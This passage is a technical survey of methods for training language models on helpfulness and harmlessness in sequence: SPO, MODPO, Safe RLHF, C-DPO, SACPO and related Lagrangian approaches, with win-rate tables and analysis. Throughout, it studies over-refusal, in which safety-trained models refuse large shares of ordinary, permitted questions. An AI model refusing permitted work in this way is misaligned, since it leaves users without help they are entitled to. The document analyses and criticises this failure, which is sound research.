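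Like DPO, SPO doesn't directly constrain responses outside the data. The constraint in the original problem covers everything the model might write, but the loss covers only the harmlessness pairs. In the earlier three-response example, where the data left out the safe answer, plain DPO reached its lowest loss when a refusal was about 4.9 times as likely as the harmful reply. SPO with α = 0.1 lowers that ratio to 4.0. A model that never gives the safe answer still meets this condition if it refuses 80% of the time and gives the harmful reply the other 20%. If SPO protects safe questions that are missing from the data, it must do so indirectly, by teaching refusals less strongly so that they spread less to other prompts.

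### More than two preferences

For a longer sequence, SPO adds one constraint for each earlier reward. At the third stage, substituting the expressions for r₁ and r₂ gives, apart from terms that depend only on the prompt,

r₃ = β · log( π₃ / π₂ ) − α₂β · log( π₂ / π₁ ) − α₁(1 − α₂)β · log( π₁ / π₀ ).

Lou and colleagues prove by induction that the pattern continues for any number of stages. If every α is 0.1, the coefficients on earlier stages are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, from the most recent to the oldest. The oldest preferences still have the most total weight, because the later stages have already reinforced them. Multiplying out the ideal solutions for four stages gives the rewards total weights of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, from first to last.

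The extra terms take little computation because the earlier models are frozen. A developer can compute the log probabilities of each pair under those models once and save them. If every stage uses the same pairs, as in Lou and colleagues' experiments, most of this work is already done. A developer who uses different prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness has to run each earlier model over the new pairs once, but this adds no computation to each training step.

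Lou and colleagues also propose a variant that keeps the earlier reward near a chosen threshold by solving the dual problem for α during training. Methods of this kind generally increase the weight on the protected reward when it falls below its threshold and decrease the weight when the reward is comfortably above it. The variant would bring H₂ back into the method and make it fully constrained. The results below all come from the simpler version with a fixed α.

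### Win rates

The main experiments use the altered data, in which 19% of pairs contain the stock refusal sentence. Lou and colleagues also relabelled these pairs so that the other response always counts as more helpful. The refusal is therefore rejected in about 5,100 comparisons in the helpfulness stage and preferred in all of them in the harmlessness stage.

The table gives SPO's win rates against four baselines besides plain sequential DPO, with the 7B model first and the 13B model second. Two of the baselines, Safe RLHF and RLHF with reward shaping, are reinforcement learning methods with separate reward models. Safe RLHF treats safety as a constraint, while RLHF with reward shaping combines the two rewards into one.

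| SPO's opponent | HH-RLHF helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 77.7% / 82.8% | 64.9% / 74.4% | 58.1% / 53.1% | 55.8% / 51.3% |
| RLHF with reward shaping | 80.8% / 85.3% | 67.6% / 73.4% | 58.0% / 75.0% | 56.5% / 78.9% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 47.9% / 47.2% | 47.7% / 44.1% | 63.3% / 76.1% | 65.8% / 77.6% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 64.6% / 64.0% | 68.6% / 66.3% | 48.1% / 51.8% | 46.3% / 51.0% |

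SPO was almost as helpful as a model trained only for helpfulness and about as harmless as one trained only for harmlessness. This strongly supports the method on this data. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because Lou and colleagues ran both reinforcement learning methods with default settings, and such methods are sensitive to their settings.

In the last row, SPO beat the harmlessness-only 7B model on 64.6% of the HH-RLHF helpfulness questions but beat plain sequential DPO on 81.5%. The 13B models show the same gap. Win rates against a common opponent are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the plain sequential model was less helpful than a model with no helpfulness training at all. Forgetting alone would not explain this, since a model that had entirely forgotten its first stage should be roughly level with the harmlessness-only model. Perhaps the first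 stage lowered the probability of one sentence thousands of times, which gave the small LoRA correction an efficient way to control that sentence, and the second stage only had to reverse it. Whatever the reason, plain sequential DPO was an unusually weak baseline here, which makes SPO's lead over it look larger.

GPT-4 judged all of these comparisons. On 1,450 pairs that people had also ranked, Lou and colleagues found that its choices matched the human rankings 99.5% of the time on safety but only 63.7% on helpfulness. Random errors would pull the win rates toward 50%, so they cannot explain an 80% win rate, but a systematic bias could, such as GPT-4 favouring longer answers more than people do.

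Training on the original PKU-SafeRLHF-30k data started with harmlessness, so the extra term protected harmlessness during the helpfulness stage. SPO beat plain sequential DPO on 76.9% and 76.2% of the questions in the two harmlessness sets, and on 53.1% and 56.3% in the two helpfulness sets. SPO's win rates against Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model built on a stronger base, ranged from 48.8% to 60.4%.

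The advantage was smaller on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,100 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. After training on the four in that order, SPO won 57.3%, 55.3% and 57.6% of comparisons with plain sequential DPO on the first three qualities and 49.4% on the last. SPO should produce this pattern of gains on the earlier preferences and none on the latest. But the gains are modest, and the model trained with plain sequential DPO evidently kept much of what it had learned. Lou and colleagues also compared SPO with four DPO models, each trained on one of the qualities. SPO's overall win rates against them were 56.2%, 56.0%, 70.1% and 61.0%.

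### A similar term in an earlier method

SPO was not the first method to put a second preference into the DPO loss as a margin. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which produces a range of models with different balances between preferences. A developer first trains a reward model for one quality, then trains a language model on pairs labelled for the other. With a weight w on the second quality and 1 − w on the first, the loss is

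−log σ( (β/w) · ψ − ((1 − w)/w) · Δr ).

ψ is the shift toward the preferred response, as in φ₂ but measured from the original fine-tuned model π₀. Δr is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Each value of w needs its own training run, but all the runs share one reward model.

Lou and colleagues present the absence of a reward model as an advantage of SPO over methods based on reinforcement learning. The contrast with MODPO is much weaker. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used the implicit reward of a model that they had first trained for harmlessness with DPO, so Δr was simply βφ₁. And because ψ = φ₁ + φ₂, the expression inside the SPO loss can be rewritten:

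βφ₂ − αβφ₁ = βψ − (1 + α)βφ₁.

This is the MODPO expression with w = 1/(2 + α) and a rescaled β. Plain sequential DPO corresponds to w = 0.5, and SPO with α = 0.1 to w = 0.476. SPO and MODPO therefore minimize the same loss when the reward is implicit and there are two preferences. However, SPO continues training from the stage-one model, while MODPO starts again from the original fine-tuned one. Lou and colleagues also point out that SPO takes on one preference at a time, while MODPO handles them all in one round. In their four-marker demonstration, MODPO produced no response with all four markers, though they note that very little of the data was aligned on all four preferences.

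Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on a 7B Alpaca model with 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of adversarial prompts with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They trained models at six values of w and compared them with reinforcement learning on the same weighted rewards. To compare the methods fairly, they relabelled the data with two existing reward models and used the same models as judges. MODPO's trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was at least as good. It did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can get a high harmlessness reward just by refusing. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. On a second task, writing long answers to questions about a given text, the times were 9.4 and 34.0 hours, and MODPO again did better on quality.

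They also tried an ordinary reward model in place of the implicit one, and swapped which quality supplied the margin. No version was clearly better, so the results do not depend much on either choice. The experiments show that a margin term can balance helpfulness and harmlessness on dangerous requests. But because every safety prompt was adversarial, they do not show whether the term prevents refusals of safe requests.

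### Why a small α has a large effect

Lou and colleagues repeated the harmlessness stage on the 7B model with six values of α and scored the results with the reward models from Safe RLHF. Higher scores are better in both rows.

| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness reward | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

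They read this as a steady trade-off, and both rows do move in the expected direction. But nearly 90% of the total gain in helpfulness comes from raising α from 0 to 0.05. Multiplying α by 14 after that adds only 0.60. Harmlessness also drops sharply over the first step, hardly changes between 0.05 and 0.1, then declines fairly evenly.

The theory predicts a much smaller jump than this. With exact optimization, SPO gives a model proportional to π₀ · e^(((1 + α)r₁ + r₂)/β). Setting α to 0.1 raises the weight on helpfulness only from 1, its value in plain sequential DPO, to 1.1. In the three-response example, this moves the probability of the safe answer from 0.94 to 0.95. If the harmlessness data also add a spillover of 3 to the refusal's reward, the same change in α lowers the refusal probability from 52% to 47%. In the experiment, the refusal rate after five epochs fell from 46% to zero.

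One possible explanation is that φ₁ was enormous for the pairs that mattered. The extra term equals α times the stage-one margin, so a very large margin could remove nearly all of a pair's effect on training. Pairs with the stock refusal sentence are obvious candidates, since that sentence was the rejected response in thousands of pairs in the helpfulness stage. But for α = 0.05 to cut a pair's starting weight to a tenth of its normal value, the stage-one margin would have to be about −59, whereas DPO's own updates on a pair fall below 1% of their maximum once its margin passes 4.6. With β at 0.1, a margin of −59 means a combined shift of 590 in log probability, which seems too much for a pair whose preferred response is a 13-word sentence. Lou and colleagues do not report the values of φ₁, though anyone who reran the experiment would have them saved.

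A smaller difference might instead grow during training. Refusals are easy to learn, and the plain model refused most often after its first harmlessness epoch. If SPO gives agreeing pairs a little more influence in the first few hundred steps, the model may learn to avoid harmful content in some other way before it comes to rely on refusals. The remaining pairs would then already have a low loss and would change the model little. This would fit the table, which shows a jump between two kinds of outcome and then a gradual trade-off within the better one. A finer sweep between 0 and 0.05, with several random seeds, would test this explanation.

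Always picking the most likely next token could also exaggerate the change, because a fall in the probability of refusing from 52% to 47% can then turn a certain refusal into a certain answer. But this works only for questions where refusing was barely more likely than answering, and it is hard to see why that would be true of nearly all of the 92 refused questions.

The altered data cannot be the whole explanation. On the original pairs, which had no inserted sentence, α = 0.1 was still enough to win about 76% of the harmlessness comparisons. SPO was also slightly ahead on helpfulness there, although giving more weight to one reward should normally lower the other. Chance could also explain the jump in the sweep, because it all depends on the single run with α = 0. But the five runs with the term are consistent with one another, and the plain 13B model collapsed too, so chance probably doesn't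 account for all of it.

### Later comparisons and the role of β

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use SPO as a baseline in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They trained Llama-3 and Mistral-7B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence, taking the helpfulness and truthfulness data from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. Their DPO baseline appears to be plain sequential DPO. Each cell gives the scores for DPO, MODPO and SPO in that order.

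| Model and data | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 / 56.5 / 58.4 | 70.9 / 71.4 / 71.1 | 67.0 / 65.8 / 64.2 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 / 71.0 / 66.2 | 72.9 / 69.4 / 68.2 | 66.5 / 62.1 / 62.0 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 / 58.1 / 68.1 | 72.9 / 73.4 / 75.5 | 66.6 / 60.0 / 61.6 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 / 71.4 / 84.0 | 73.2 / 61.6 / 65.2 | 66.0 / 59.3 / 56.3 |

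The harmlessness score is the share of safe replies to openly harmful requests. SPO raised it by 6 to 45 percentage points across all four settings but lowered truthfulness by 3 to 10 points. An independent group therefore found that the extra term substantially changes the balance between preferences. MODPO did about as well as SPO on Llama-3 but kept less harmlessness on Mistral.

The plain model here failed in the opposite way, though, so this does not replicate the refusal result. It complied with too many harmful requests and stayed helpful on ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues also gave every preference equal weight, which probably corresponds to a much larger α than 0.1, and used a learning rate ten times as high as Lou and colleagues'. Even the ideal theory predicts a sizeable effect at equal weights, so the puzzle of the small α remains. Huang and colleagues' own method, which rewrites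 the training prompts so that each one tests more than one quality, had a higher average score than SPO in all four settings. They argue that extra loss terms cannot make up for prompts that test only one quality.

Lou and colleagues report their DPO and SPO results only at β = 0.1, so the most useful missing comparison is with plain sequential DPO at other values of β. In the ideal case, SPO with α = 0.1 gives exactly the same final model as plain sequential DPO with the first-stage β lowered from 0.1 to 0.091. Few researchers would expect such a small change to eliminate refusals. A larger β in the second stage is a more realistic alternative. Wachi and colleagues tried many values, and their models lost little helpfulness on unaltered data without any extra term in the loss.

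A fair test would be to train plain sequential DPO on the altered data with a range of second-stage β values and plot helpfulness against harmlessness alongside the α sweep. If some β brought its scores close to SPO's 6.82 and 1.18, the extra term would be convenient but unnecessary. If none did, weighting each pair by its earlier margin would have an effect that a uniform penalty cannot reproduce.

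## The view that safety should be a constraint of adjustable strength

SPO protects helpfulness while a model learns harmlessness. Other researchers instead maximize helpfulness and require only a minimum level of safety. In their view, a harmlessness stage leads to refusals because it is applied at the wrong strength. Plain sequential DPO keeps rewarding safer responses after the model is already safe enough, and because refusals are so easy to learn, much of the extra training teaches the model to refuse. They therefore look for the right strength, which they express as a single number, λ.

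### The multiplier

In the notation used so far, the developer wants to

maximize E[ r₁(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ), subject to E[ r₂(x, y) ] ≥ b.

Here b is the minimum average harmlessness. As in SPO, the requirement becomes a priced term in the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[ r₁ ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + λ · ( E[ r₂ ] − b ).

The multiplier λ sets how many units of helpfulness one unit of safety is worth. Training looks for the model that maximizes L and, at the same time, the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes it. If the model falls short of b, the last bracket is negative, so raising λ lowers L, and λ goes up. If the model is safer than b requires, λ falls, possibly to zero. Once the two searches settle at a value λ*, the best model is the one that ordinary training on the combined reward r₁ + λ*·r₂ would produce, without a separate constraint.

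This works whenever some model strictly exceeds the safety minimum. Wachi and colleagues remark that such a model is easy to get if one ignores usefulness, since it can refuse anything that might be unsafe. An over-refusing model, though undesirable, is therefore enough to guarantee that λ* exists.

The earlier three-response example shows why the value of λ matters. If the harmlessness data again add a spillover of 3 to the refusal's reward, training multiplies that spillover by λ along with the rest of the harmlessness reward.

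| λ | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 60% | 74% | 48% | 4% |
| Refusal | 3% | 21% | 52% | 96% |
| Harmful reply | 36% | 5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

A developer who tolerates harmful replies 5% of the time would set λ at about 0.55. Plain sequential DPO, with λ = 1, cuts harmful replies to a tenth of that rate but more than doubles refusals. Without the spillover, however, the safe answer would stay about 18 times as likely as the refusal at every λ, so setting λ too high would do no damage on this prompt. Blaming excess refusals on a badly set λ therefore means assuming that harmlessness training already favours refusals over equally safe answers.

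Values of λ* from experiments with different reward scales are not comparable, because λ* would halve if a scoring model doubled all its safety scores.

### Safe RLHF

Most later work starts from Safe RLHF, a method built by Dai and colleagues. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, with a higher cost meaning more harm. An ordinary preference model gives only relative scores, which can't be used to set a limit because they don't show which score counts as safe. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second term to the cost model's loss, which uses the crowdworkers' safe and unsafe labels to push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

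Ideally, every response the model could write would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + a · λ_old · ( average cost − limit ),

where a is a step size and the average is a moving one over recent responses. In the second of their three rounds, the limit was −3, a was 0.04 and λ started at 0.5. If the average cost at that point were −1, which is 2 above the limit, λ would rise to about 0.52. If it were −5, λ would fall to about 0.48. The language model's own update gives helpfulness a share of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a share of λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 0.5 helpfulness has two thirds of the weight.

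The falling weight on safety limits the pressure towards refusal. Once the model is under the harm limit, another refusal does little for safety and still scores badly on helpfulness, which the model is trained on throughout. A harmlessness stage that contains only harmlessness pairs has no helpfulness signal to offset the pressure to refuse.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, the starting model, to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B, by 364 points on the Elo scale used for chess players. Dai and colleagues then compared the moving λ with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Helpfulness suffered at weights of 5 and above, harmlessness suffered at 0.5 and below, and weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF.

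The comparison does not establish that adjusting the safety weight during training helps. In theory, a fixed weight equal to λ* gives the same model as an adjustable one, and a grid that jumps from 2 to 5 could easily miss that value. Adjustment may help by weighting safety heavily early and less later, but showing this would take a finer grid. Safe RLHF also had other protection against refusals. Some of its training prompts were unrelated to safety, and a separate loss term kept training the model on the Alpaca instructions.

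The evaluation also did not test for over-refusal. Its prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and attacks on the model, and it used the same prompts to judge helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues found in early tests that this overstates how helpful cautious models are, because judges rate a safe reply to a dangerous question as helpful. In their test on 129 ordinary requests, the model from the first Safe RLHF round had a win rate of 59.6% over Alpaca-7B, compared with 79.2% for a model trained with DPO for helpfulness alone.

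Some evidence suggests that λ did not fall far enough. That first-round model had a cost limit of 0, but when other researchers scored it on 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, its average cost was −11.64. With the cost so far below the limit, training should have given up some of the surplus safety for more helpfulness. The prompts differed from those in training, which may explain part of the gap. The zero point is also imperfect, since the cost models for the second and third rounds put about 15% of responses on the wrong side of it.

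### Alternating DPO with updates of λ

Those scores come from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* by Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), who wanted to apply the constraint without reinforcement learning. Their method, constrained DPO (C-DPO), still needs a reward model and a cost model, but uses them only to score responses. For a given λ, each response gets the score r − λc, where r is its reward and c its cost. The higher-scoring response in each pair becomes the preferred one, and ordinary DPO trains on the relabelled pairs. The researchers then sample four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, measure the average cost, adjust λ accordingly and repeat the process. They keep the most helpful model among those that met the limit.

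The model was Llama 2 7B, trained on 15,000 BeaverTails pairs with a cost limit of 0. λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4. The table gives average scores on the 2,000 test prompts and the standard deviation of the cost.

| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
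| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 used up nearly all of the safety margin and raised the reward by almost half, as the theory predicts. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative because that model was built on the older LLaMA and C-DPO was trained with the same scoring models used to evaluate it.

The last row also shows a weakness of the whole approach: a model can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give many harmful responses. Both models satisfied the constraint, but in the last row the average is just under the limit and the costs vary very widely. If costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of the responses at λ = 0.4 would be on the harmful side of zero, compared with 22% at λ = 1. The real distribution is probably less regular, but Liu and colleagues confirm that the λ = 0.4 model gave more harmful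 responses. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, it gave practical advice, while the λ = 1 model turned to permits and customs declarations.

### Realigning a helpful model

C-DPO has to run DPO again for every new λ. Wachi and colleagues avoid this with Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO), which trains once for helpfulness and once for safety. It rests on a theorem about the best model for the constrained problem:

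π*(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(λ*·r₂(x,y)/β) / Y(x),

where π₁ is the ideal model after the helpfulness stage and Y(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The helpfulness reward has disappeared from the formula because π₁ already contains it. Solving for r₂ gives

r₂(x, y) = (β/λ*) · log( π*(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + (β/λ*) · log Y(x),

and from here the derivation is that of DPO. The second stage is therefore ordinary DPO on the harmlessness pairs, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β.

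A larger λ means a smaller β/λ, which lets the model move further from its helpful starting point. At λ = 10, reaching a given margin requires ten times the shift in log probability that it requires at λ = 1.

Plain sequential DPO with the same β in both stages is SACPO with λ = 1. That value follows from keeping β the same, and nobody chose it for its safety level. SPO gives the helpfulness reward a total weight of 1 + α, so its usual α of 0.1 corresponds in the ideal case to a λ of about 0.91.

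Wachi and colleagues also bound how far a real SACPO model can fall short of the ideal in helpfulness and in safety. The bounds depend on uncertainty about the helpfulness reward, uncertainty about the harmlessness reward (multiplied by λ*), and the error in λ. They grow exponentially with the sum of these three errors divided by β. At β = 0.1, a combined error of 0.1 multiplies part of the bound by e², or about 7, and an error of 0.2 multiplies it by about 55. These are worst cases, and the proof assumes that both rewards are linear functions of a known set of features, so the practical lesson is only qualitative, namely that a small β makes the result very sensitive to a wrong λ.

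### Testing the dial

The main experiments used Alpaca-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, with three epochs per stage. GPT-4 compared each trained model with Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness on the 129 ordinary AlpacaEval requests and harmlessness on 83 adversarial prompts. In the table, the helpfulness stage always comes first, with β = 0.1.

| Safety stage | λ | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
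|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| β/λ = 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| β/λ = 0.05 | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| β/λ = 0.025 | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| β/λ = 0.01 | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |

Raising λ has roughly the effect the theory predicts, with helpfulness declining gently and harmlessness climbing until λ = 4. At λ = 2, SACPO matched the first-round Safe RLHF model on harmlessness (69.2%) and beat it by more than 12 points on helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues report very small standard deviations, but these only measure how much GPT-4's verdicts varied when it judged the same responses three times. With so few prompts, chance could move a helpfulness figure by about 8 points and a harmlessness figure by about 10, so neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart.

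In principle, each stage can use any algorithm derived from the same closed-form solution. Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable and so needs no pairs. KTO worked well as the helpfulness stage before DPO for safety, with harmlessness win rates from 67.6% to 85.6%. It failed as the safety stage, where harmlessness stayed between 45.4% and 53.0%, about level with the untrained Alpaca-7B, and helpfulness fell as low as 47.9%. The researchers guess that KTO does not suit safety training but leave the reason open. The theorem does not account for this difference, since it treats the two algorithms as interchangeable.

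Reversing the order of the stages also tests the theory. Training for safety with β = 0.01 and then for helpfulness with β = 0.1 has the same ideal solution as the last row of the table. The results were close, with 67.2% for helpfulness and 80.7% for harmlessness in the reversed run, compared with 62.7% and 79.3% in the table. The theory failed when both stages used β = 0.01. That model's helpfulness win rate was 42.8%, so it was less helpful than Alpaca-7B even though its final stage trained it for helpfulness.

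### Why the same setting collapsed elsewhere

Lou and colleagues' model, which refused 46% of ordinary questions after its fifth and last harmlessness epoch, had λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the same values as in the second row of the table. Wachi and colleagues did not count refusals, but their win rates limit how many there could have been. A refusal of an ordinary request would almost always lose to Alpaca-7B's answer, so a model with a helpfulness win rate of 73.1% could have refused at most about 27% of the requests, and probably refused far fewer. Even at λ = 10, the maximum is about 37%.

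β cannot explain the difference, since it was the same. The base model is a weak candidate too. Wachi and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 2 7B, the model that collapsed for Lou and colleagues, on unaltered HH-RLHF data. With λ at 1 and 2, harmlessness improved a great deal and helpfulness fell slightly. In a further run with Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a different architecture, on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, the safety stage had λ = 0.5 and helpfulness even rose a little. Longer training is not the answer either, because the collapsed model's refusal rate was highest, at 62.5%, after the first of the five epochs and was lower at the end. LoRA may have contributed. But the obvious remaining difference is the stock refusal that Lou and colleagues had inserted into 19% of their pairs.

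This counts against the view that the strength of safety alone explains the refusals. On natural pairs, a tenfold increase in λ lowered helpfulness by about 10 points, while on the altered pairs, λ = 1 was already enough to ruin it. The three-response example suggests that the two causes multiply, with the model starting to refuse when λ times the spillover reaches about 2.9. Even λ = 10 is tolerable if little reward spills over to refusals, but if a lot does, the developer needs a λ well below 1. The main SACPO experiments included no value that low.

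### Averaging two models

SACPO leaves open how to choose λ. Updating it during training, as Safe RLHF does, requires repeated measurements of how safe the model is, and Wachi and colleagues consider these too noisy and the repeated training too slow. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, runs the safety stage once with a λ that is certainly too large. It then averages the weights of the resulting over-cautious model with those of the helpful model it started from:

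new weights = q · (over-cautious model) + (1 − q) · (helpful model).

At q = 0 this is the helpful model, and at q = 1 it is the over-cautious one. A developer can try several values in between without further training. The experiments used the λ = 10 model from the table.

| q | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |

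The q = 0.75 model has higher win rates on both helpfulness and safety than the models trained directly with λ = 1 or 2, and it also did better than averages of two models trained separately for each quality. Wachi and colleagues describe the averaging as an approximate way to find λ*. But if it only rescaled λ, the averaged models should lie on the same trade-off curve as the directly trained ones, and they appear to lie above it. Averaging may cancel some of the damage that an aggressive second stage does to unrelated behaviour. The evaluations used only 129 and 83 prompts, so the advantage is suggestive at best.

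### Computing λ before training

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) object that a deliberately conservative λ may not solve the problem the developer posed. They also criticize C-DPO for retraining the model at every step, and Safe RLHF for adjusting λ before the model has converged under the previous value. They instead compute λ* first and then train the model once.

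The closed-form solution makes this possible. For any λ, the highest value that L can reach is

D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_y[ e^((r₁ + λ·(r₂ − b))/β) ] ],

where the inner average runs over responses y from the original model. Computing it takes only a stock of sampled responses with their scores. D is convex, so it has a single valley, and λ* is at the bottom. Its slope at any λ is the average harmlessness of the corresponding ideal model minus b, which one can estimate by reweighting the samples. The 0.55 in the three-response example likewise came from arithmetic, with no training.

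Huang and colleagues turned this into two algorithms. MoCAN scores responses with separate reward and safety models, finds λ*, relabels pairs by the combined score, and runs DPO on them. PECAN first trains one DPO model for helpfulness and one for safety, then uses their implicit rewards as the scores in place of separate scoring models.

The experiments used 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, with eight different safety targets. MoCAN predicted the safety gains of the trained models well. In GPT-4's comparisons, it gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the methods tested, which included Safe RLHF and DPO on each quality alone. PECAN did slightly worse, apparently because the probabilities of the two DPO models only roughly reflect human preferences. SPO and SACPO could have the same problem, since both assume that a trained model's probabilities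 encode the reward accurately.

The estimate of λ* stabilised with about 600 prompts, but it was too high when there were fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict targets. This is probably because a small sample contains few responses that are both safe and helpful, so the calculation has to raise λ further to reach the target. The overestimate encourages refusals. Any errors in the safety scores also affect the method. If the scores favour a refusal over an equally safe answer, even a correctly calculated λ will be based on a faulty reward.

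*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) skips the training. It finds λ by a similar one-dimensional calculation and applies it while a frozen model is generating. In the most successful version, the model writes several complete responses and the system returns the one with the best combined score. The results approached those of DPO-style training, and a developer can adjust the strength of the safety constraint without changing the weights.

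### What an average limit allows

The constraint sets a minimum level of safety but does not limit refusals. A model that refuses everything meets any reasonable limit, and only the helpfulness term in the objective penalizes it. That term is an average over the training prompts, so if most of them are dangerous questions, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, refusing the few safe ones lowers it only slightly. Because the safety limit also applies to an average, a model can offset harmful answers to some prompts by needlessly refusing safe ones, and still meet it, wherever the cost model rates a refusal as safer than a harmless answer.

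Much of the later work still constrains an average and improves the training method. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs to train three models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the reward models and proves that its updates of the model and λ converge. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps λ in its language-model experiment. This also limits the pressure towards refusal, but a constraint that requires a λ above the cap is not met.

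Other researchers doubt that the Lagrangian method makes models as safe as intended. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing λ with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit, which should ease concerns about refusals. The limit still applies to the average, which the paper defends by arguing that a limit on every response would make training brittle. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter about timing, requiring every model that runs during training to meet the constraints, including temporary variants used only to collect feedback.

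*Every Sample Counts* (2026) replaces the average constraint with one for each unsafe prompt, requiring the probability of a refusal to exceed a threshold. Within these constraints, it keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe one on ordinary instructions. Extra caution on one prompt can no longer offset a harmful answer to another, and the objective now directly penalizes needless refusals of ordinary requests. But someone has to sort the prompts into ordinary and unsafe beforehand, and borderline prompts are protected from needless refusal only if the developer includes some among the ordinary instructions.

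## The view that the DPO loss itself is at fault

SPO and SACPO both keep DPO's loss function and change only the numbers that go into it. Other researchers think the function is the problem. In their view, DPO can train a model badly on a preference pair even when β and λ are well chosen, because its loss sets no limit on the margin, only weakly constrains responses outside the data, and can make the preferred response less likely.

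### Margins without a ceiling

The DPO loss on a pair, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin m grows and never reaches zero. The best margin depends on how often the preferred response would win if many people judged the pair. If it wins with probability p, the expected loss is lowest at

m = log( p / (1 − p) ).

A response that wins 80% of the time should have a margin of about 1.4, and one that wins 99% of the time should have a margin of about 4.6. A response that always wins should have an infinite margin. Preference datasets usually give each pair a single label, so the loss treats every preferred response as if it always wins.

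In that case, β no longer controls where training ends, because an infinite margin requires an infinite shift in log probability at any β. The number of training steps and the learning rate then limit how far the model drifts.

Harmlessness data are especially prone to this. Judges might disagree about which of two good answers to a cooking question is better, but almost all of them would rank a refusal above instructions for a serious crime, so collecting more labels would hardly lower p.

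DPO's gradient on a single pair is very weak once the pair's margin passes about 5. But all pairs update the same weights, so these small gradients add up when the same refusal is the preferred response in thousands of pairs. The lack of a limit on the margin can therefore explain why training overshoots, but explaining why this affects safe questions still requires some spillover from dangerous prompts to safe ones.

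### A weak hold on unseen responses

The DPO loss ignores responses that are missing from the pairs, as the earlier three-response example showed. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a starker example of how badly this can go wrong. It has three possible responses and one preference pair, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| Probability of | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
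| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A model with the lowest DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |

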